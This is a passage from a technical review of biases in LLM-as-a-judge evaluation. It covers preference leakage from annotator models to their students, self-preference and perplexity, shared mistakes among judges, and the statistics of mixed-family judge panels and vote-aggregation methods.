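The paper describes this as about the level of random guessing. That description fits GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the most leakage, but Llama's 29.8% is too far below 50% to look like guessing. Llama seems to have detected a difference between the students' text but usually attributed the text to the wrong student.

The differences are easy to learn from examples. BERT, a small language model from 2018, was trained on 80% of the three students' answers and identified which student wrote each of the rest with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. The judges had no such examples, and GPT-4o would not have learned in training how a Mistral model trained on its answers writes. The students' answers do carry clear traces of their annotators, though. These judges mostly failed to recognize the source of those traces, but leakage does not require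 recognition, because a judge could respond to the traces without knowing where they came from.

### Style and format

If judges respond to the traces themselves, removing them should reduce leakage. Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers to neutralize the style (such as tone and sentence rhythm), format or wording, while keeping the meaning. The table shows the preference leakage scores before and after.

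| Answers | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 2.3% | 18.8% |
| Without style | 9.0% | 3.3% | 14.6% |
| Without format | 9.8% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| Without wording | 11.2% | 2.4% | 18.2% |

Removing style roughly halved the leakage score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The score for GPT-4o and Llama barely changed, but that pair had almost no leakage to begin with. The result for Llama and Gemini is less encouraging, because that pair started with the highest score and lost less than a quarter of it at best. Changing the wording made almost no difference for that pair.

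The three reductions for GPT-4o and Gemini add up to 22.5 points, more than the 17.5 there were to remove, so the categories must overlap. Qwen rewrote every answer in all three conditions, which probably made both students write more like Qwen. The experiment needed a further condition in which Qwen paraphrased the answers without targeting any feature. Without it, the results support the claim that surface features in general cause leakage, but give little evidence about which ones. Li and colleagues also conclude that GPT judges respond more to style and Llama judges more to format. Each score combines two judges, so it can't show how either one responds, and for Llama and Gemini the two rewrites had practically the same effect.

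Gemini 2.0 was the judge in this test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available. The starting score of 17.5% is close to the 18.4% that the original judges produced on AlpacaEval. If the figures are comparable, the newer Gemini favoured the student about as much as the annotator had. The earlier test with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro had suggested that changing versions cuts leakage by more than half, but given this result, a project shouldn't count on that reduction.

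Other evidence on style depends on how researchers measure it. In *Who Judges Matters*, a general measure of the similarity of two models' texts in meaning and style did not help predict the judges' verdicts (p = 0.91). But that measure largely misses lists, headings and hedging, the sort of habits a student model picks up. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that both the style of the answers and the data used to fine-tune the judge influence self-preference. The effect of fine-tuning data fits the inheritance results, in which a preference for certain text passed from one model to another through training data.

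### Text the judge finds predictable

The usual measure of how predictable a model finds an answer is perplexity. For an answer with tokens *t₁* to *t_K* and a prompt *p*,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid t_{<k}, p)\right)$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the judge gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.08, the cube root of that is 0.43, and the perplexity is 1/0.43, or 2.3. If a synonym with a probability of 0.05 replaces the second token and the other two probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to 5, which means the judge is on average as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones.

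Supervised fine-tuning makes a student more likely to write what its annotator would write, so the annotator and models related to it should find the student's answers predictable. In *Who Judges Matters*, adjusting for predictability cut the same-family coefficient by 61%.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) first proposed that this causes self-preference, in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared eight judges from 2023 with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-4 had the largest bias. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time, but when they preferred the other answer, it agreed only 42.5% of the time. This 52-point difference overstates the bias, because even a fair judge would disagree with many of the votes against GPT-4. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and when a much stronger model loses a vote, the vote is often a close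 call or a mistake.

For the six judges whose perplexities it could calculate, the team compared verdicts with the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six favoured the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. When perplexities were similar, those four also treated their own answers much like anyone else's, as expected if predictability fully explained their self-preference. The team could not calculate perplexities for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the test excluded the model with the largest bias. The team later found that several Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also responded to perplexity more than people do.

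Newer studies suggest that predictability plays a smaller role. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined judges' preference for English answers over Chinese ones and found that it correlated only weakly with the difference in log perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4, or 9% to 16% of the variation). The preference for English also remained when the difference in perplexity was held constant. Pombal and colleagues compared judges' own answers with other models' answers in the same quarter of the perplexity range. In the most predictable quarter, judges still wrongly passed their own failed code 1.48 times as often as other models' failed code. On medical conversations the ratio was just 1.03, so little self-preference remained. The other quarters contain too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

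Every model should find its own text fairly predictable, so predictability doesn't easily explain why self-preference varies so much between judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, all the judges favoured their own medical answers, but the two GPT judges did so most, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answer almost three places higher than other judges did. Li and colleagues found that only one of their annotators, Gemini, clearly favoured its students. They suggest that some annotators have a more distinctive style, which gives a student more to copy. Nobody seems to have measured how predictable each annotator finds its student's answers, although this would be easy for Llama, whose weights are public.

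The synonym experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because swapping two words makes an answer both harder to recognize and less predictable. In a second experiment, which separates the two explanations better, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. That should have made the competitor's answer more familiar and reduced self-preference. Instead, self-preference increased, as did the judge's ability to pick out its original answer. With the style difference gone, the judges apparently relied on which answer they agreed with.

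### Shared mistakes

A judge without an answer key has to work out its own answer, then check whether the answer it is grading matches. A model that shares the judge's misconceptions will match more often.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this kind of similarity, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It uses multiple-choice questions. Let *p₁(o)* and *p₂(o)* be the probabilities that two models give to option *o*. The observed agreement is the chance that they would pick the same option, averaged over the questions in the test *D*:

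$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{o} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *a₁* and *a₂*, and every question has *n* options, the agreement expected from two independent models is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{n-1}$$

The similarity is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

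$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

For example, two models that are each right 60% of the time on four-option questions would agree on 41% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 60%, their similarity is (0.60 − 0.41)/(1 − 0.41), or about 0.32. Unrelated models also tend to find the same questions easy, so a positive value doesn't prove that two models are related.

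The team used 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test. They calculated how similar the models were from their answers to the multiple-choice version, then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%.

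Much of the 0.84 correlation arises because better models are also more similar to a good judge. The correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, with accuracy held constant, and it was still distinguishable from zero for all nine judges. This is good evidence that shared beliefs distort scores, though some such effect is almost inevitable when judges mark from memory. The evidence is also only correlational. Showing causation would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and Goel and colleagues say nobody knows how to do that yet.

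A result from Pombal and colleagues is better explained by shared mistakes than by a judge recognizing its own text. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly passed about 3% of the programming tests that unrelated models had failed, 20% of those it had failed itself and 30% of those GPT-5 had failed. If it favoured text it recognized as its own, it should have been most lenient with itself. The two OpenAI models may instead misread the same problems in the same way. But GPT-5 is the stronger programmer, and its remaining errors are hard for any judge to spot, so some of the 30% is not due to the models being related.

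Shared mistakes probably matter less for leakage from annotators to students. Mathematical errors are definite and a judge could easily repeat them, so if shared mistakes were a major cause, mathematics should show plenty of leakage. Instead, it had the lowest leakage score of any question type. One possible reason is that a small student makes its own mathematical errors before it gets far enough to make GPT-4o's. A stronger student might inherit more of GPT-4o's errors.

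### What the explanations imply for remedies

The table sets out what each explanation predicts for three simple remedies.

| Cause of the preference | Hiding names | Rewriting the answers | Using a judge from another family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Helps, unless the text gives the author away | Helps | Helps |
| Style and format | No effect | Helps | Helps, unless that family has a similar style |
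| Predictability | No effect | Helps if an unrelated model rewrites both answers | Helps |
| Shared mistakes | No effect | No effect | Helps where the families' mistakes differ |

The label experiments are reason enough to hide model names from the judge, and doing so has no downside. The main pairwise benchmarks already hide them, but Li and colleagues measured all their leakage on unlabelled answers, so hiding names does not prevent it.

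Some evidence supports rewriting the answers, which removed up to half of the leakage for GPT-4o and Gemini. But it left most of the leakage between Llama and Gemini in place, and paraphrasing brought no improvement when Li and colleagues tried it on human-labelled comparisons. Rewriting also can't remove shared mistakes, and if the judge itself rewrites both answers, it may become more biased than before.

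All four explanations predict that a judge from another family will help, so using one is the safest choice while the cause remains uncertain. Mistakes shared across families limit how much this can help. Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five different families tended to wrongly pass the same criteria, in a test where every model had failed and any "pass" was an error. The problem may also be growing. Across 130 open models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measurement is worth repeating on the models now used as judges.

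## Does a panel of judges from different families remove the bias?

A judge from another family avoids the annotator's family preference, but it has its own biases. Many benchmarks therefore use a panel of judges from different developers, who all score the same answers, and then average the scores or take a majority vote. This dilutes a bias that only one judge has, but it can't correct mistakes that all the judges make, and judges from different families share many mistakes.

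### One biased judge or three

Suppose a student deserves a win rate of 50%, but a judge related to its annotator gives it 68%. If two other judges both give it 50%, the average is 56%, which reduces the bias from 18 points to 6. With *n* judges, a bias of *b* in one of them moves the average by *b*/*n*. If all three judges favor the student by 18 points, the average is also off by 18, and adding a fourth judge with the same bias doesn't reduce the error.

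In a majority vote among three, one judge can change the outcome only when the other two disagree. If those two vote at random, they disagree half the time, and the 18-point bias moves the result by 9 points. If they disagree on only 20% of questions, it moves the result by about 3.6 points. The real shift in that case is probably larger, since judges tend to disagree on close calls, where bias has the most influence.

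The human votes in Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage allow a small test. The table compares them with the average of the three judges (GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama). Each figure is again the first-named student's win rate.

| Students compared | Humans | Lowest and highest judge | Average of three judges | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o student against Gemini student | 53.0% | 40.2%, 58.4% | 49.3% | −3.7 |
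| GPT-4o student against Llama student | 62.0% | 67.8%, 76.2% | 72.0% | +10.0 |
| Llama student against Gemini student | 36.0% | 17.1%, 46.0% | 34.0% | −2.0 |

In the first and third comparisons, the judges erred in different directions, so averaging removed most of the error. In the second, all three overrated the GPT-4o student, so the average was 10 points too high.

The panel's average was off by 5.2 points per comparison. Using only the one judge in each comparison that was unrelated to both students would have given an average error of 9.3 points. The panel did better mainly because its two related judges tended to lean in opposite directions. Three comparisons of 100 questions each are too few to rely on, and the biases could cancel only because both annotators were on the panel. A project that compares a student trained on GPT-4o's data with an ordinary baseline has no judge with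 an opposing bias.

Length biases can cancel in the same way. In *CoEval*, GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to give longer answers lower scores (a correlation of −0.18), while the small open model SmolLM2 tended to give them higher scores (0.23). The average score of the four-judge panel had a correlation of 0.01 with length.

The largest reported reduction in self-preference comes from *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), in which judges chose between résumés written by people and by language models. GPT-4o's self-preference fell from 82% to 30% when two small Llama models joined it in a majority vote. But Llama 3.3 70B's self-preference fell from 79% to 23% when it voted with the same two models, so an all-Llama panel did at least as well as a mixed one.

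The two small judges didn't need to be accurate to reduce the bias, either. If their votes had nothing to do with who wrote a résumé, the panel would keep GPT-4o's bias only where they disagreed with each other. If they disagreed on 37% of pairs, the bias would fall from 82% to 30%. But they would also outvote some of GPT-4o's good decisions.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested every possible group of three judges on sentiment and toxicity ratings. Groups of different models had a little over a third less bias than single judges. Averaging three unrelated errors of similar size would reduce the error by about 42%, so these judges' biases overlapped only slightly. Adding a second judge helped most, and each further judge helped less.

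Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote reduced self-preference on programming problems for four of five judges. On instructions that a program can verify, the reductions were too small to be sure they were real. They also analysed all 2,497 possible committees of two to six judges from their 12, and committees with more model families did not have lower self-preference. Mistakes that the families share explain some of the self-preference that remained after the vote.

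### The original panel

Mixed panels became popular after *Replacing Judges with Juries*, in which researchers at the AI company Cohere replaced GPT-4 with three cheaper judges: its own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. On five of the six test sets, the judges compared an answer with a reference answer, and the majority decided whether it was correct. On the sixth, an early version of Arena-Hard, the researchers averaged the judges' ratings.

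The table shows how well each judge agreed with human raters on three question sets (Cohen's kappa), and how closely its Arena-Hard ranking matched the ranking from Chatbot Arena's voters (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match).

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.667 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 | 0.676 |
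| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 | 0.730 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 | 0.722 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 | 0.778 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on every measure, and it cost between a seventh and an eighth as much as GPT-4 Turbo. But Haiku alone achieved over 90% of the panel's gain over GPT-4, averaged over the three question sets, and it beat the panel on HotpotQA. In ranking nine models, the panel put four of the 36 pairs in the wrong order, Haiku five and GPT-4 six.

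GPT-4 was also a weak baseline for this task. It tended to bring in outside knowledge instead of just comparing the answer with the reference. Telling it not to overthink raised its agreement on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, level with GPT-3.5.

To measure bias, the team compared the accuracy that each judge assigned to each tested model with the accuracy that human raters assigned. The panel's errors had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, against 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the highest of any judge. On one test set, each model that also served as a judge received its most inflated score from itself. The panel also scored its own members and other models from the same families, so it diluted these preferences without excluding them.

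Today's panels often use the strongest models instead of cheap ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), for instance, takes the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and cites their high agreement as evidence that this verdict is a stable measurement. The verdict may well be stable, but it could still be wrong, because judges that make the same mistakes also agree.

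### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' mistakes overlap on a panel of nine judges from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The judges labelled items from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people labelled every item, and the most common human label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of its three datasets (MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI), with equal shares of items on which people mostly agreed, partly agreed and disagreed. The task in MNLI and SNLI is to decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations.

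For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, counting each verdict as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. A correlation of zero means that one judge's mistakes give no information about the other's. On MNLI, the average over the 36 pairs was 0.391.

This correlation determines how much averaging helps. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of *k* judges' errors has variance

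$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right]$$

The average of *m* independent judges would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

$$m = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

As *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Three judges with the same correlation give 1.7 effective votes and five give just under 2, so the last four of the nine judges add only about 0.2. The nine judges had 2.35 effective votes on SNLI and 2.48 on AlphaNLI.

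The ceiling of 2.6 assumes that any new judges would be as correlated as the existing ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on the same three datasets and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine judges had. The formula implies an average correlation of between 0.43 and 0.49 among the 32 judges. The panel matched the full spread of human labels as closely as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly chosen people would. For a similar panel that rated toxic comments, the figure was 1.5 people.

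Some correlation is unavoidable because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli simulated panels of ten people by drawing labels at random from the 100. The panels had 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes on the three datasets. These figures imply correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 between people, compared with 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 between the judges. Items that people find hard may therefore explain about a fifth of the judges' correlation on MNLI, but half of it on AlphaNLI.

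Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' output made little difference, leaving between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number to 1.94.

Asking one judge many times does not solve the problem. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), which had models predict the results of A/B tests, found that 16 votes from one judge were equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.6 independent votes. In Yang, Hou and Yang's *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), sampling a small Qwen judge five times instead of once raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors had been independent.

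### How accurate would independent judges be?

Kohli also estimated how much the overlap reduces accuracy. At each of three difficulty levels, the study measured how often each judge gave each label, for each correct label. A simulation then drew each judge's vote separately from those rates and took the majority, 10,000 times per item. The simulated judges have the same individual error rates as the real ones, but their errors are independent within a difficulty level.

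Kohli repeated the analysis on 1,000 items from RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two answers and the dataset specifies which is better. This task is much closer to the pairwise judging on AlpacaEval than sorting sentence pairs is. The average error correlation was 0.44.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
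| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The real panel was between 7 and 22 points less accurate than the simulated one. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. In about half of those 51, the judges labeled the item a contradiction when most people did not, so they seem to apply a looser standard for contradiction.

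The 22-point gap on MNLI probably overstates what independence could achieve, because the simulation treats items within a difficulty level as equally hard when they still vary. Using ten levels instead of three raised the share of the gap that difficulty explained from 6.8% to 13.5%, and finer levels might explain more. Nine randomly chosen people would also sometimes miss the majority label on items where the 100 annotators were almost evenly split. The RewardBench gap of 6.8 points is a better guide for benchmarks that compare answers, since each pair there has a known better answer.

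### Why do different companies' models make the same mistakes?

The three most correlated pairs of judges in Kohli's panel on MNLI were all from different families: Claude and Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o and Claude (0.59), and Mistral and DeepSeek (0.56). The two OpenAI judges had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two Llama judges, while pairs from different families averaged 0.39. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel to 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the 2.09 that panels of seven of the nine judges averaged.

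Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to err on the same hard items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, supports this. It compared multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time.

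On the leaderboard with 71 models, this agreement was only 2 percentage points higher when two models came from the same company, but about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the leaderboard with 349 open models, sharing a company and an architecture added 14 points, while the same difference in accuracy added 5.

Accuracy doesn't fully explain Kohli's top pairs, though, because they didn't include Qwen3-32B or Llama 4 Maverick, the two most accurate judges on MNLI. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o may instead have learned similar conventions about what one sentence implies, which differ from those of the people who labelled the data.

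Models from different companies may also share a hidden lineage. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. A panel containing both would look mixed, but the two would have practically one vote between them.

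Family may still matter. On RewardBench, pairs from the same family had a correlation 0.11 higher than other pairs, compared with 0.05 higher on MNLI. Both figures rest on only two same-family pairs, but RewardBench is the more relevant test because its judges compare answers.

Shared errors can also raise every student's score. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, this overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, most of all those from the same company. Small students are usually weaker than their judges, so a whole panel may score a student too high on factual questions, whichever model was its annotator.

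### Better than which judge?

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and *Replacing Judges with Juries* seem to contradict each other about whether panels are worthwhile. *Replacing Judges with Juries* mainly compared its panel with GPT-4, although its tables also include each panel member. Kohli suggests instead that the comparison was with the average individual judge.

Kohli's own results fit both conclusions. On MNLI, GPT-4o was right 64.6% of the time, the average judge 67.5%, the panel 72.0% and the best judge 71.8%. Replacing GPT-4o with the mixed panel would have helped considerably, but replacing Qwen3-32B would not have.

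But without the human labels, nobody could have known that Qwen3-32B was the best judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI and RewardBench, yet a project that chose it for that reason would have got 68.3% on MNLI, 3.7 points less than the panel. *CoEval* found a similar pattern across three tasks with reference scores. The four judges' correlations with those scores ranged from −0.04 to 0.31, and the best judge on one of the tasks was not the best overall. The judges' average score had a correlation of 0.24, lower than the best judge's but far higher than the worst's.

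When labels are available, a single judge can be a better choice than a panel. *SLMJury* (2026) studied small models that mark answers right or wrong. The best of its ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, while Microsoft's Phi-4 alone scored 89.55% with a third of the compute.

However, a judge that is accurate on labelled items may still favour its own family. Even the most accurate judge available could give its own student a few extra points, and a test on unrelated models' answers would not detect this. So a project that knows which judge is most accurate still has a reason to add judges from other families.

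### Can a better voting rule help?

A plain majority vote gives every judge the same weight and ignores how much their errors overlap. Suppose two answers are equally likely to be better before the vote. Judge A is right 80% of the time and prefers the first answer, while judges B and C are each right 70% of the time and prefer the second.

The majority picks the second answer. If the judges' errors are independent, weighting their votes by accuracy gives the same choice. The probability of these three votes is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.098 if the second answer is better and 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.072 if the first is, so the second has a 58% chance of being better.

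Now suppose that B and C are so similar that they always vote alike. C's vote then adds no information, and the two probabilities become 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The first answer now has a 63% chance of being better, even though the votes and each judge's accuracy are the same as before.

The 1979 Dawid-Skene method estimates each judge's accuracy without ground-truth labels. It infers the correct answers from the votes, uses them to estimate the judges' error rates, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. It assumes errors are independent, so if judges B and C always agree, both will look accurate and judge A will look worse than it is.

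Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. Their model, which borrows its form from the physics of magnets, gives a probability to every possible set of votes. For three judges A, B and C, when the correct label is *y*, it is

$$\log P(v_A, v_B, v_C \mid y) = c + h_A v_A + h_B v_B + h_C v_C + W_{AB}\,v_A v_B + W_{AC}\,v_A v_C + W_{BC}\,v_B v_C$$

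Each vote *v* is 0 or 1, and *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *h* terms, which change with *y*, describe how readily each judge votes 1, and the *W* terms describe how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote 1 together. In the simpler version, *W* is the same whichever label is correct, and the result is a weighted vote that accounts for overlap between judges. In the fuller version, *W* depends on the label, so agreement between judges is itself evidence about which label is correct. If two judges usually agree about bad answers and split over good ones, two matching votes for "good" can suggest that the answer is bad.

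In the paper's three-vote example, assuming independence gives one label a probability of 96.8%, while the correct model gives it 3.8%. But two of the three judges in that example usually vote for the wrong label, so an ordinary panel is unlikely to produce a reversal that large.

Their experiments used six judges from four developers to assess relevance, toxicity and news summaries. The fuller model was right 90% of the time on relevance, 79% on toxicity and 68% on summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote that assumes independence. Their conference poster reports similar gains of 6 to 10 points. The method needs no human labels, but it has to estimate 42 *h* and *W* terms for six judges. It reached those accuracies after training on 1,000 to 3,000 items, more than the 500 questions in Arena-Hard v0.1 or the 805 in AlpacaEval.

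A related method for numerical scores comes from Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. It assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges at once. One is the quality of the answers, and the others are shared tastes, such as a liking for long answers. It splits the inverse of the scores' covariance matrix Σ into two parts:

$$\Sigma^{-1} = S - L$$

*S* contains direct links between particular judges, and *L* contains the effects of the hidden factors. By default, the method treats the strongest factor in *L* as quality. Across 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8%.

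*CARE*'s default of treating the strongest factor in the judges' scores as quality is risky for preference leakage. If every judge on a panel rewards polished formatting more consistently than it recognizes quality, the strongest factor will be formatting, and *CARE* will keep it and discard quality as a shared bias. When the assumption is in doubt, Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the chosen factor against a small set of human ratings.

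*ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) addresses judges that fail outright, for example when software records a malformed reply as a score of zero, which happened with 3.4% of replies on one benchmark. It replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single number, this is the ordinary median. In the opening example, the median of 50%, 50% and 68% is 50%, which removes the biased judge's influence. With three judges, the median can withstand only one bad judge, and if two share a bias, the median is biased too. When judges make only ordinary random errors, the mean is more precise.

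Kohli tested some of the older rules. On MNLI, weighting judges by their accuracy raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%, and Dawid-Skene lowered it to 70.7%. The best result from either rule was Dawid-Skene's 0.8-point gain on AlphaNLI, which closed 10.5% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. Weighting judges by the correlations between their errors closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered the panel's accuracy by 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli considers that method unstable and excludes it from the headline finding that established methods close at most 11% of the gap.

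The evidence doesn't fully support Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes. Giving all the weight to the best judge is itself a weighting scheme, and it would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. The effective number of votes describes an equally weighted average, so it doesn't limit every possible rule. Weighting by accuracy did little partly because it barely differs from a majority vote when judges have similar accuracies.

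The newer methods might therefore recover more than 11%. If *CARE*'s best result carried over to MNLI, it would cut the panel's 28% error rate by 7.5 points, about a third of the gap. Kohli did not test *CARE* or the Ising models. Their reported gains are over other ways of combining votes, so they may still do worse than the best single judge. A project with a few hundred human labels could compare these options on its own data, but a project without labels has little basis for choosing between them.

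### Which judges belong on the panel?

Adding judges can make a panel less reliable. In *CoEval*, the two judges that agreed most had a combined reliability of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect consistency. Adding a third judge reduced this to 0.45, and adding a fourth reduced it to 0.40. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models with under two billion parameters. *CoEval* concludes that a panel's composition matters more than the number of judges, and it weights each judge by how well it agrees with the rest of the panel.

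Weighting judges by their agreement with one another works well against broken judges. Adding three judges that gave random, constant or reversed scores lowered the plain average's correlation with the reference scores from 0.24 to 0.13, and weighting by agreement brought it back to 0.23. But with four good judges and five bad ones that shared an error, the bad judges formed the consensus and the ranking was reversed.

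*CoEval* treats agreement between judges as a sign that they are reliable, while Kohli counts correlated mistakes against a panel. Both can be right, because judges may agree by recognizing quality or by making the same errors, and only labels can show which. Without labels, selecting judges for agreement may favour closely related models, which a project worried about preference leakage needs to avoid.

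Researchers who have labels can select judges for both accuracy and independence. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and 25% to 56% more diverse on their measure. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The accuracy gains are small and may partly reflect luck, because the panels were chosen and scored on the same items.

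None of these selection rules considers which model annotated the student's training data. Before applying them, a project can leave the annotator and its known relatives off the panel, which should weaken the panel only slightly. Removing any one of Kohli's nine judges lowered the effective number of votes by at most 0.13 and accuracy by at most half a point, and six of the nine removals raised accuracy.

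## What does disagreement between judges reveal?

A panel's final verdict doesn't show how its members voted. Some projects therefore have a person review the questions on which the judges split. This catches many ordinary errors. It is less useful against preference leakage, because judges related to the annotator may all favour the student's answer, and questions with unanimous votes aren't sent for review.

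Judges disagree for different reasons. The question may have no clear answer, in which case people would disagree too, and human labels won't settle it. A judge may be wrong, for example because it missed a false date, and a few human labels will expose the mistake. Or judges from one model family may share a preference that other judges lack, such as a preference for headings and bullet points. This is hard to see in any single vote but shows up as a consistent lean over many questions.

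### What a split vote predicts

The usual measure of a split is vote entropy. If a share *p_c* of the judges votes for label *c*, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

A unanimous vote has an entropy of zero. When nine judges split 8 to 1, the entropy is −(8/9) ln(8/9) − (1/9) ln(1/9), or 0.35. A 5–4 split gives 0.69, almost the maximum for two labels.

Kohli reports the nine-judge panel's accuracy at each level of entropy on the 1,000 MNLI items. Each level corresponds to one way of splitting nine votes, so this table lists the results by the number of votes for the winning label.

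| Votes for the winning label | Items | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 319 | 29 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 178 | 38 | 78.7% |
| 7 | 159 | 56 | 64.8% |
| 6 | 176 | 68 | 61.4% |
| 5 or fewer | 168 | 89 | 47.0% |

The panel was right on 63.1% of the 681 split items. When there are three labels, the number of winning votes may predict accuracy slightly better than entropy does. A 7–1–1 vote has nearly the same entropy as a 5–4 vote, but the panel was right on 74% of the 7–1–1 items and only 47% of the 5–4 items. However, there were only 27 items with a 7–1–1 vote.

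A person who reviews every split item will see 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but will have to review 681 items, or 68% of the dataset. Reviewing the same number of items at random would turn up about 191 errors. A project with less time could review only the items where the winning label had six votes or fewer. Those 344 items make up about a third of the dataset and contain 157 errors, a little over half of the total.

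Disagreement doesn't reveal the other 29 errors, because the judges' mistakes overlap and their votes are unanimous. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) proposes a score for finding such errors without human labels. The score combines the panel's uncertainty, how poorly the judges' votes fit a statistical model of the panel, and how easily small changes to the input alter the verdict. It finds some errors under strong consensus, but could presumably still miss a bias that persists when the input changes slightly.

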